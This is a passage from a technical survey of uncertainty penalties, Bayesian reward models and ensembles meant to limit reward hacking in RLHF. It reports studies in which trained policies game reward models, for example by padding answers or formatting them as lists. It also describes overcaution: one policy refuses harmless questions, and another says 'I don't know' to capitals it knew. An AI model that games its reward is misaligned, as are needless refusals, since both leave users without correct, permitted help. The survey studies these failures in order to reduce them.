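where M summarises the features in the training data and b sets the size of the region from which the adversary can choose. The penalty applies to the average features, so opposite uncertainties cancel. Leaving out the reference responses, suppose formal answers have a feature of +1, informal ones have −1, and a separate penalty on either would be 1. A policy that is formal half the time has an average feature of 0 and pays nothing, while one that is formal three-quarters of the time pays 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

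The reference responses also help with the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues build M from the features of individual responses rather than from differences between responses, so a shared feature, such as the prompt's difficulty, appears to be well measured. That feature cancels in v if the policy and the references answer the same prompts.

Wang and colleagues have the adversary maximise regret, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same altered rewards, instead of minimising the chosen policy's reward. Suppose the estimated rewards of two responses are 1 and 0, and the adversary can change them by a total of 2. If the adversary minimises reward, the best policy ignores the estimates and picks each response half the time, because favouring either one would let the adversary reduce the policy's reward further. If it maximises regret,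 the best policy picks the first response 75 per cent of the time. When the total change is 1 or less, both methods always pick the first response. As the total grows beyond 1, the regret-based policy moves gradually towards an even split, whereas the reward-based policy switches to one immediately.

### What a penalty costs if the posterior is right

In the example, choosing A over B because of the penalty gives up 0.6 units of expected reward. If the two posteriors are independent, the margin of B over A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so there is a 68 per cent probability that B is better. In return, the chance of a negative reward falls from 1.5 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a negative reward would be.

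When the penalty makes best-of-n sampling choose A over B, the loss in expected reward can't exceed the difference between their penalties. At β = 0.5, B's penalty is 1.44 and A's is 0.25, so the limit is 1.19. A penalty that is the same for every response causes no loss, because it doesn't change their ranking.

Penalties that vary between responses affect the choice much as noise does. Suppose 100 responses have correct posterior means that follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Choosing the response with the highest mean gives an average true reward of 2.51. If the penalties are unrelated to the means and roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average falls to 2.24. If their standard deviation is 1, it falls to 1.77, the same as when we chose on noisy estimates in the first example.

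The penalty does much less harm when the uncertain responses also have low posterior means. In the example with 50 well-measured and 50 poorly measured responses, shrinkage had already pulled the poorly measured ones so far towards zero that they rarely came first. A moderate penalty would therefore change few choices.

A penalty increases the expected reward in the choice between A and B only if the posterior mean overstates B's advantage by more than 0.6, which is half of B's standard deviation.

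## What experiments show about uncertainty penalties and over-optimisation

Whether a penalty helps in practice depends on how much real reward models overrate uncertain responses, which only experiments can measure. In the usual experiment, researchers optimise with and without the penalty and compare the gold rewards. But the penalised run may have a higher gold reward because it uses an ensemble average, which is usually a better estimate than one model's reward, or because its reward model was more accurate from the start. The penalty may also only keep the policy close to its starting point, which a larger KL penalty or a smaller n would do just as well. A higher peak in the gold reward is therefore better evidence than a smaller fall after the peak.

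### A Laplace penalty in best-of-n sampling

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested a penalty on posterior uncertainty, using models that are small by current standards. A Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model, fine-tuned on human preferences, labelled the better one. The team trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels and used Laplace-LoRA to estimate the variance of each reward. They then sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts.

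One pool of responses gives the whole best-of-n curve. If we sort N responses from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, response i is the best of a random subset of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected gold reward at n is the average of the gold rewards with these weights. At n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, all the weight falls on one response per prompt, so the end of the curve depends on only 1,000 responses.

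Without a penalty, the gold reward began to fall at very large n. Penalties based on the standard deviation and on the variance both reduced this decline, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL. Yang and colleagues report these results only as curves of normalised reward, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

Both runs used the same mean rewards, because a Laplace approximation leaves the fitted weights unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. The uncertainty is also epistemic, but it is measured for individual rewards instead of differences between rewards, so it may depend partly on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point.

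The penalty weights are harder to reconcile with the posterior. The main experiments used values of k from 1 to 10. If a posterior is Gaussian and correct, the probability that the true reward is at least ten standard deviations below the mean is less than 10⁻²³. A weight that large makes sense only if the posterior is far too narrow or the penalty has some other benefit. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned weight may compensate for miscalibration. When Yang and colleagues raised k as high as 30, performance worsened more with the standard deviation penalty than with the variance penalty.

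Adding Laplace variances to an ensemble also improved on the ensemble alone. Yang and colleagues also report that their method achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The paper's appendix is supposed to give the settings for reinforcement learning but lists none. It includes one response from a badly over-optimised language model. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the model wrote a long paragraph that repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, transparency and integrity. The response had a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

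### Averaging an ensemble and penalising its spread

Yang and colleagues took their set-up from Coste and colleagues, who had used it to test ensembles of reward models. Yang and colleagues report that all three rules in Coste and colleagues' study (taking the average reward, taking the lowest reward and penalising variance) reduced over-optimisation, so some of the benefit of an ensemble comes from averaging. A variance penalty also adds errors, since Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in a variance estimated from five members at about 71 per cent.

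Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, separated the effect of averaging rewards from the effect of penalising uncertainty. They trained five LoRA adapters on the same language model and used the standard deviation of their rewards as the uncertainty. Adapters trained this way tend to agree too much, so the team added a loss term that encourages them to differ. The term stacks the adapters' matrices and increases the ratio of the stacked matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall size. This ratio is higher when the adapters' rows point in different directions.

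In the first task, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy summarised Reddit posts, and the reward models had 350 million parameters. A 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the training pairs and scored the results. In the second task, question answering, the policy and the reward model were both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. People provided the labels, and a separate 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the results.

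The ablation used the summarisation task and four random seeds. The policy still over-optimised significantly when it was trained on the average of the five rewards. Subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from this average eliminated the over-optimisation and led to a higher final gold reward, although the final proxy reward was lower.

The comparison with standard RLHF is less informative because the methods differed in several ways. The standard method used one fully fine-tuned reward model, no uncertainty penalty and a different form of KL penalty. In summarisation, the new method reached a higher gold reward at a lower KL. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, so keeping the policy closer to its starting point probably does not fully explain the result. A better reward model may also have contributed.

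The size of the spread also depends on the weight of the diversity term, so the spread isn't a posterior standard deviation. But the term did make the spread a better warning signal. With ordinary adapters, the uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL of about 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from the over-optimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. With the diverse adapters, it rose more gradually throughout.

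Zhai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is weak on some of the responses where it is most needed. If the policy produces a bad response that is now half as probable as it was, the KL penalty on that response is β·log(½), or −0.69β, which acts as a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates the response, the KL term does not counteract the error. However, the average KL penalty over all the policy's responses is never negative, so the problem affects individual training samples, not the objective itself.

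### A learned spread in reinforcement learning

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested an uncertainty penalty on larger models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model on four public preference datasets, then used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. They trained the proxy on half of the preference data and a separate reward model, used as the judge, on the other half.

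The proxy outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function averaged over a Gaussian margin with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². For a mean margin of 2, increasing the margin's standard deviation from 0 to 2 lowers the probability from 88 to about 77 per cent. For a mean of −2, the same change raises it from 12 to about 23 per cent. Maximum likelihood therefore reduces the standard deviation on pairs that the model ranks correctly and increases it on pairs that it ranks incorrectly. This is a model of label noise, with no prior and nothing that makes s shrink as labels accumulate.

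The code printed in the paper's appendix averages the loss over random draws of the margin, whereas the formula averages the probability and then computes the loss. When the mean margin is −2, increasing the standard deviation from 0 to 2 lowers the formula's loss from 2.13 to about 1.49 but raises the code's loss from 2.13 to about 2.36. The logistic loss is convex, so with this code any spread raises the loss, even on pairs that the model gets wrong. If the experiments used this code, training pushed every s towards zero, and the spreads that remained did not measure disagreement between labellers.

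The penalty isn't s itself. It is λ times the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. For two Gaussians the overlap, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The overlap equals 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate, so a response with an unusually high mean gets a small penalty. Suppose the earlier responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, whereas one with a mean of 4 has an overlap of 0.14, or 0.52 if its standard deviation is 3. The penalty is smaller for the outlier even when its reward is three times as uncertain. When a policy is exploiting errors in the reward model, such outliers should get a larger penalty, but they get a smaller one, at least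 until they become common in the comparison set.

The penalty nevertheless worked well. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. An ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models delayed the fall slightly. The new method delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the new reward model was only slightly better than Bradley-Terry, so most of the gain came from the penalty. The main experiments used λ = 10. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The curves are plotted against training steps instead of KL, so the delay might be partly due to the policy moving more slowly, but slower movement alone would not explain the higher peak.

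It is less clear what the penalty measured. As the team reversed more of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed, then fell. The overlap was also 48 to 110 per cent higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat. Sun, Cheng and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method detects both label noise and epistemic uncertainty. But conflicting labels and unfamiliar topics could both increase the overlap by bringing the mean rewards closer together, without any change in s. During PPO, the overlap rose and later fell, although one would expect epistemic uncertainty to keep growing as the policy moved away from the training data.

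A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its method reduces the weight of a reward when ensemble members disagree and also when human annotators do. This lets a developer penalise unfamiliar responses, controversial ones or both. Unlike subtracting a penalty, however, discounting a negative reward moves it towards zero, which makes the response more attractive.

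### A Bayesian reward model without a penalty

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model rather than subtracting an uncertainty penalty. Their reward is a sum over about a thousand factors, each with an activation that depends on the response and a weight that is the same for all responses. Both are non-negative and have Gamma priors, which favour solutions where most values are close to zero. The aim is to stop weak cues such as length from influencing the reward. They approximated the posterior with a variational method and used a logit link on pairs.

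The best-of-n test used proxies with 2 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. Each of 1,000 prompts received up to 405 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model provided the gold scores. With Gemma 2 as the base model, Bradley-Terry gave its own selections the highest proxy rewards of the three methods shown, but those selections had the lowest gold rewards, and the Bayesian model's had the highest.

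This could simply mean that the Bayesian model is a better reward model. For the original Gemma, accuracy on new comparisons from the same collection rose from 68.8 per cent with Bradley-Terry to 74.2 per cent with the Bayesian model. On a set of difficult pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The Bayesian part may not explain much of the improvement. The training loss gives the priors a weight of only 10⁻⁵, whereas in a standard variational posterior the prior on each response's own activations would have a weight of 1, so these priors barely constrain the activations. Accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7 per cent with the weight reduced to 10⁻⁶, 72.5 per cent at the usual setting and 64.5 per cent for Bradley-Terry. The gain more likely comes from the non-negative structure than from the posterior.

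A drawback of that structure is that it can reward needless refusals. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds strongly to them, for example to "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" in reply to a question about how to blow up a balloon. Because neither the activation nor the weight can be negative, this factor can only raise the reward of such a refusal.

Duan and colleagues also used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies, with a reward model built on Skywork. They report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 75.0 per cent for one policy and from 55.7 to 62.3 per cent for the other. But the eight scores listed for the starting models average 67.5 and 62.1 per cent, so the gains are actually 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the larger gain comes from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, where accuracy rose from 33 to 72 per cent. Training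 on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the rise may reflect a change in how it phrases answers. Training the second policy with the original Skywork reward model instead gave a slightly higher average of 62.8 per cent.

### A penalty on unfamiliar responses

An uncertainty penalty can be computed without a posterior. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a separate network, the predictor, to reproduce one of the reward model's hidden layers. The training data are a language model's own answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The predictor tends to reproduce the layer less accurately for answers unlike those it trained on, and its squared error is the penalty. This calculation uses no preference labels, so the penalty can't measure how well labels determine a reward.

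The team tested the method in best-of-n sampling with up to 512 answers, or 5.2 nats. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote the answers, and an OpenAssistant reward model scored them. The gold reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n for each method and then at n = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains a range of difficult reasoning tasks.

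| Task | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty raised the peak by 3.3 points, a gain that choosing a smaller n could not have produced. Every column used the same reward model, with no ensemble, so the gain did not come from averaging or a more accurate reward model. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a harmful reward model.

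The predictor's measure of familiarity also reflects formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one example, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 misread a question about laundry and left out the hash signs, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues describe this as a preference for familiar answers in the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following the format rather than from better reasoning.

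Further tests suggest that the prediction error is useful but is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. Larger predictors reproduced the hidden layer more accurately but selected worse answers, apparently because they could also reproduce it for unusual answers. When the predictor learned to copy a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9 per cent at the best penalty weight, compared with 81.0 per cent for the original method.

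*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives a condition under which unfamiliarity can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the error in the reward is linear in the response's features h, so that it equals Δᵀh for some unknown Δ. Let Σ be the covariance of the features over the starting model's responses, and suppose the error's variance over those responses, ΔᵀΣΔ, is at most B. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

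|Δᵀh| ≤ √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The second factor measures how far the response is from familiar ones, so a penalty on distance covers the worst possible error. The bound also implies that this penalty doesn't help when the reward model is poor even on familiar responses, because B is then large and the penalty has to outweigh the reward, much as it did on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard.

Yu and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for an idealised model, in which their method's advantage over plain best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √log N, where N is the number of answers drawn. They assume that the learned reward is wrong only in unfamiliar directions. A reward model that has learned a false preference from its training labels, such as one for long answers, does not meet this assumption.

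### Model judges and human judges

The judge determines which mistakes an experiment can detect. In Yang and colleagues' study and Zhai and colleagues' summarisation task, the gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The proxy was therefore meant to learn the gold model's scores, and any difference between its scores and the gold model's is the proxy's error. But these labels come from a single consistent model, which makes them much easier to learn than the judgements of people who disagree. Yang and colleagues' proxy was also a hundred times smaller than its judge, which may have left an unusually large amount of error for a penalty to remove.

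The other studies trained on existing preference data and used another reward model as the judge, which can miss errors that both models share. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained the proxy and the judge on two halves of the same data. If the labellers favoured long answers, both models would probably learn to reward length, and the judge's score might keep rising while the answers got worse. Zhai and colleagues' question-answering judge was also trained partly on the same Anthropic data as the proxy. Checking for correct answers, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this problem but works only for questions with a known answer.

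Only Duan and colleagues report a direct human evaluation. Two people with PhDs compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had written them. One preferred the trained policy 26 times and the starting model 21 times, with 3 ties. The other preferred the trained policy 25 times and the starting model 10 times, with 15 ties. On average, the trained policy won 51 per cent of these comparisons and lost 31 per cent. When GPT-4.1 judged the same two models on the full benchmark, the trained policy won 50 per cent and lost 22 per cent.

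The first person's result could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the opponent was the model before reinforcement learning, not a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward. The test suggests that training improved the answers, but it can't show that the Bayesian reward model reduced over-optimisation. That would require comparing policies trained with and without the new method, at several amounts of optimisation.

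Sun, Cheng and colleagues give two examples of differences people might notice in such a comparison. The policy trained with Bradley-Terry, when asked how much alcohol a person can drink per day, replied that the question violated principles of personal responsibility and public health. It also refused to help someone who asked how to get free clothes. The policy trained with the penalty answered both questions.

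### Links and penalties in separate experiments

None of these experiments changes only the link function. Yang and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues all fitted logit models to pairs of responses, and Sun, Cheng and colleagues averaged a logistic function over Gaussian rewards. Fang and colleagues compared a Gaussian reward model with Bradley-Terry, but the Gaussian model also learned a variance for each response. None of the studies combines a penalty for posterior uncertainty with human choices among three or more responses.

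The experiments on choice models by Kallus, by Xu and colleagues and by Tang and Feng changed the link, the number of options or the training objective, but did not penalise posterior uncertainty. We therefore can't simply combine their results with those on uncertainty penalties. A link that improves the order of the mean rewards might make the posterior worse, and a penalty tuned for one link might be too strong or too weak for another.

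A direct test would train logit and probit heads on the same features and labels, with equivalent priors and the same posterior approximation. It would convert both sets of rewards to a common scale before applying the penalty, and include a run without the penalty for each link. The labels would need to contain some mistakes, because labels from a consistent gold model would probably hide most of the difference between the two posteriors. To test correlated noise, people would also need to choose from sets of three or more responses that include near-copies.

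## When the posterior is confident and wrong

A posterior divides probability among the rewards a model can express. If none of them is right, more labels still concentrate the probability, usually on the reward whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in robots. A person pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table. Bayesian updating only compares the candidates with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong.

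### A missing feature

Suppose each useful fact in an answer is worth 1 unit of reward to people. In every training pair, one answer is 100 words longer than the other and contains one more useful fact. Under a logit link, labellers pick the longer answer 73 per cent of the time. The reward model's only feature is length, and it fits these choices perfectly by assigning a reward of 1 to every extra 100 words.

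A policy can now add 500 words of padding and no facts. The reward model predicts that the padded answer's reward is 5 higher than the original's, but their true rewards are equal. Each label adds a curvature of 0.197, so with a nearly flat prior and N labels, the posterior variance of the length weight is 1/(0.197N).

| Labels | Predicted lead of the padded answer | Posterior standard deviation of the lead | True lead |
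|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.011 | 0 |

More padding increases the standard deviation and the predicted lead in the same proportion. With 10,000 labels, a standard deviation penalty would need a weight above 44 to make padding lower the penalised reward. A variance penalty with a weight of 1 would stop the padding, but only after about 98,000 extra words.

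The labels in this example contain no mistakes beyond ordinary noise. The model also predicts new pairs of the same kind correctly, so a test set drawn from the same source would not reveal the error.

Labelling the optimised outputs would reveal the error. Suppose people compare 1,000 padded answers with the originals and split evenly. Adding these labels to the 10,000 old ones cuts the length weight from 1 to 0.30. The model then predicts that 57 per cent of people will prefer the longer answer in the ordinary pairs, when 73 per cent do, and that 81 per cent will prefer the padded answer, when 50 per cent do. The new labels show that the model cannot fit both kinds of pair, but fixing it requires a feature that measures factual content.

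Bobu and colleagues look for this kind of misfit directly by inferring the reliability of the human input along with the objective. If reliability comes out low under every candidate objective, the candidates probably leave out something the person cares about. In the length example, this check would find nothing wrong until people labelled some padded answers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: a flexible model can explain most inputs fairly well, so a missing objective can look like slight noise.

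### When unfamiliar responses do widen the posterior

The outcome changes if the model also has a feature for the number of facts. Both weights have independent N(0, 1) priors. The training pairs always change length and facts together, so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. With many labels the sum is 1, but the length weight still has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The padded answer's predicted lead is then 2.5, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −1.0, so the padded answer no longer scores higher. Twenty labels on padded answers, split evenly, would reduce the predicted lead to about 0.04 and its standard deviation to 0.44.

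The padded answers are equally unfamiliar in both versions, but the posterior widens only in the second, where the model can represent the possibility that people were choosing facts rather than length. A large reward model has thousands of features, which probably capture an obvious novelty such as rhyming verse but may not capture whether a citation is real. If a true answer and a subtly false one have identical features, a linear head gives them a margin of zero with zero posterior variance, which amounts to certainty that they are equally good.

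Statistical guarantees for cautious selection usually rest on assumptions that rule out this case. For example, Liu and colleagues choose the response with the highest lower confidence bound in best-of-n sampling, and prove that its expected shortfall from the ideal choice shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features.

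### Biases that labellers share

Better features do not help if the labellers all make the same mistake. If they all prefer confident answers, whether right or wrong, more labels make the estimate of that preference more precise. A flip rate for misclicks doesn't correct this bias, because the errors all favour confident answers. Modelling each labeller's reliability can identify someone who disagrees with the rest, but a bias that everyone shares looks like part of the reward.

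*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a major benchmark. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. The experiment does not show whether this bias came from labellers or something else in training.

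On school mathematics problems, the oldest of the five models was biased towards long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, were instead biased towards short answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues compare the model's last hidden layer on matched examples, such as hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. They average the differences to get a direction, then remove the component along it from every response's representation. This reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position, but biases about flattery and the writing styles of particular language models were harder to reduce. Researchers also have to suspect a bias before they can build matched examples for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation towards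 another.

### Wrong links and tempered likelihoods

A wrong choice model can distort both the centre and the width of the posterior. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, summarise the theory for large samples. The posterior settles on the parameters whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Its covariance is approximately V⁻¹/N, where V is the average curvature of the loss, but the estimate actually varies from one dataset to another with covariance

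V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹ / N

Here Λ is the covariance of the loss gradient from a single observation. If the model is right, Λ equals V and the two formulas agree. Otherwise, a region that should contain the best-fitting parameters 95 per cent of the time may contain them far less often.

Choosing logit when the true model is probit, or the reverse, does little harm over ordinary margins, where the two links nearly agree. Ignoring correlated noise can do much more harm. In the earlier example with two popular near-copies, a softmax fitted to best-of-three picks wrongly ranks the unpopular response first. After 10,000 picks, the popular response's margin over the unpopular one has a posterior mean of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts it 14 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

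Approximations can also make a posterior too narrow, as mean-field variational Bayes did earlier. This is a different problem, because the exact posterior may be wide enough, and a more accurate calculation would recover it.

One general remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η below 1. This counts each label as a fraction η of a label, which widens the posterior. Wu and Martin compared four ways of choosing η. The most reliable overall resamples the data many times and adjusts η until 95 per cent of the resulting 95 per cent regions contain the estimate from the full dataset. That method worked well in linear regressions with wrong assumptions about noise. But when Wu and Martin fitted a logistic curve to choices generated by a mixture of two normal curves, all four methods performed poorly if the two curves were far apart.

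Tempering changes the width of the posterior but has little effect on its centre when there are many labels. In the length example with 10,000 labels, η would have to be about 0.002 to bring the true lead within two standard deviations of the prediction. An η that small gives the labels the weight of about 20. Resampling the labels would never lead us to choose it, because the model already fits them perfectly.

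### One ranking counted as six comparisons

Tempering is better suited to labels that a model has counted more than once. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) describes the usual way of splitting a ranking, which treats the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD as six independent comparisons.

The comparisons are not independent, though. AB and AC both depend on the noise in A's reward, so if the responses are equally good and A beats B, the chance that A also beats C is two-thirds instead of one-half. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking of the four responses.

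We can calculate the effect on the posterior for K equally good responses with independent noise. In a Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs, the gradient for one response's reward is its number of wins minus the expected number. Its wins in a random ranking are equally likely to be any number from 0 to K − 1, which has variance (K² − 1)/12. If the K − 1 comparisons were independent, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The true variance of the estimated reward margins is therefore larger than the reported one by a factor of

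(K + 1)/3

For K = 4 the factor is 5/3, so the six comparisons are equivalent to only 3.6 independent ones, and the posterior standard deviation is about 23 per cent too small. For K = 9, the 36 comparisons are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 45 per cent too small.

Raising the likelihood to the power 3/(K + 1), or 0.6 for four responses, corrects the width in this case. Another option is to keep only pairs that share no response, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does to make the comparisons independent. This discards useful information, because a ranking of four responses then gives only two comparisons.

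Neither correction is enough if one taste determines the whole ranking. Suppose two of the four responses are formal and two are informal, and the labeller ranks both formal ones first because they like formality. Four of the six pairs reflect that one preference, which makes the reported variance of the formality weight a quarter of what it should be. Using only two separate pairs would still count the preference twice. Treating each ranking as one observation when estimating Λ avoids this. If the same person ranks many sets, all of that person's rankings should together count as one observation.

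### Errors that every ensemble member shares

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from disagreement between separately trained models, so it can miss mistakes that its members share. *Helping or Herding?* tested whether the members make different mistakes. The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. Each model was then fine-tuned five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. One kind of ensemble combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and the other combined five that shared a pretrained model but had different fine-tuning seeds.

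The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they scored optimised responses differently, especially if their pretraining differed. The largest models were used for best-of-n selection in summarisation, and a still larger reward model judged the results. It scored the selected summary above the starting policy's summary 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 per cent with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90 per cent with the pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles used the average reward. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average seldom gave better results, although it helped slightly with the smaller models on this task.

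Reinforcement learning still found exploits that every member rewarded. The team identified five:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
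- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- The same news summaries left out numbers.

The suggested explanation is that ensemble members disagree most about responses near the boundary between good and bad. Training moves the policy far from that boundary, to responses where all the members extrapolate in the same direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem in two formulas. Let each member's error be a shared part c plus an independent part u of its own. For J members,

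Variance of the average reward's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

The shared error does not appear in the second formula, so it does not affect a penalty on disagreement. We can't detect it from the scores in any other way either, because adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as a check of the answer, or further assumptions.

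Adding members to an ensemble also has limited benefit. If the members' errors have correlation ρ, then J of them are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5 no ensemble is equivalent to more than two. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five reward models were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the plain average gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and choosing with an uncertainty penalty gave one for 13. The language model that wrote the answers was so weak that most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the test could not have detected a modest benefit.

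Tests of language models as judges show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against an ensemble of evaluators at first solved more mathematics problems, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

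Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced a shared error from the judges to the trained policy. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges of similar size as the reward. Each run had 750 training questions. The policy already answered 12 questions about the capitals of former states correctly, but a strict judge based on Qwen3.5 rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the Llama 3.1 policy refused to name 98 per cent of the other former capitals it had known, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94 per cent of the refused capitals correctly.

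Four judges from different developers tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. A majority vote of five judges removed 85 per cent of the known former capitals from one policy and 95 per cent from the other. These were yes-or-no judges rather than reward models fitted to preferences, but their errors overlapped so much that penalising disagreement would have had little effect.

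More varied pretraining can still help. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from different base models on the same preference data. Llama-based models gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Differences like these increase disagreement within an ensemble. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture, so it may become harder to find models with different errors as models improve.

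Searching for exploits has a similar limit. Adv-RM, one of the baselines in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), finds responses on which an ensemble disagrees and retrains the reward model on them. It would probably miss an error that every member of the ensemble shares. To catch it, people or answer checks would have to examine high-scoring responses even when the ensemble agrees about them.

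### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty might still limit the damage when the posterior misses an error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if the chance that X exceeds t eventually shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t.

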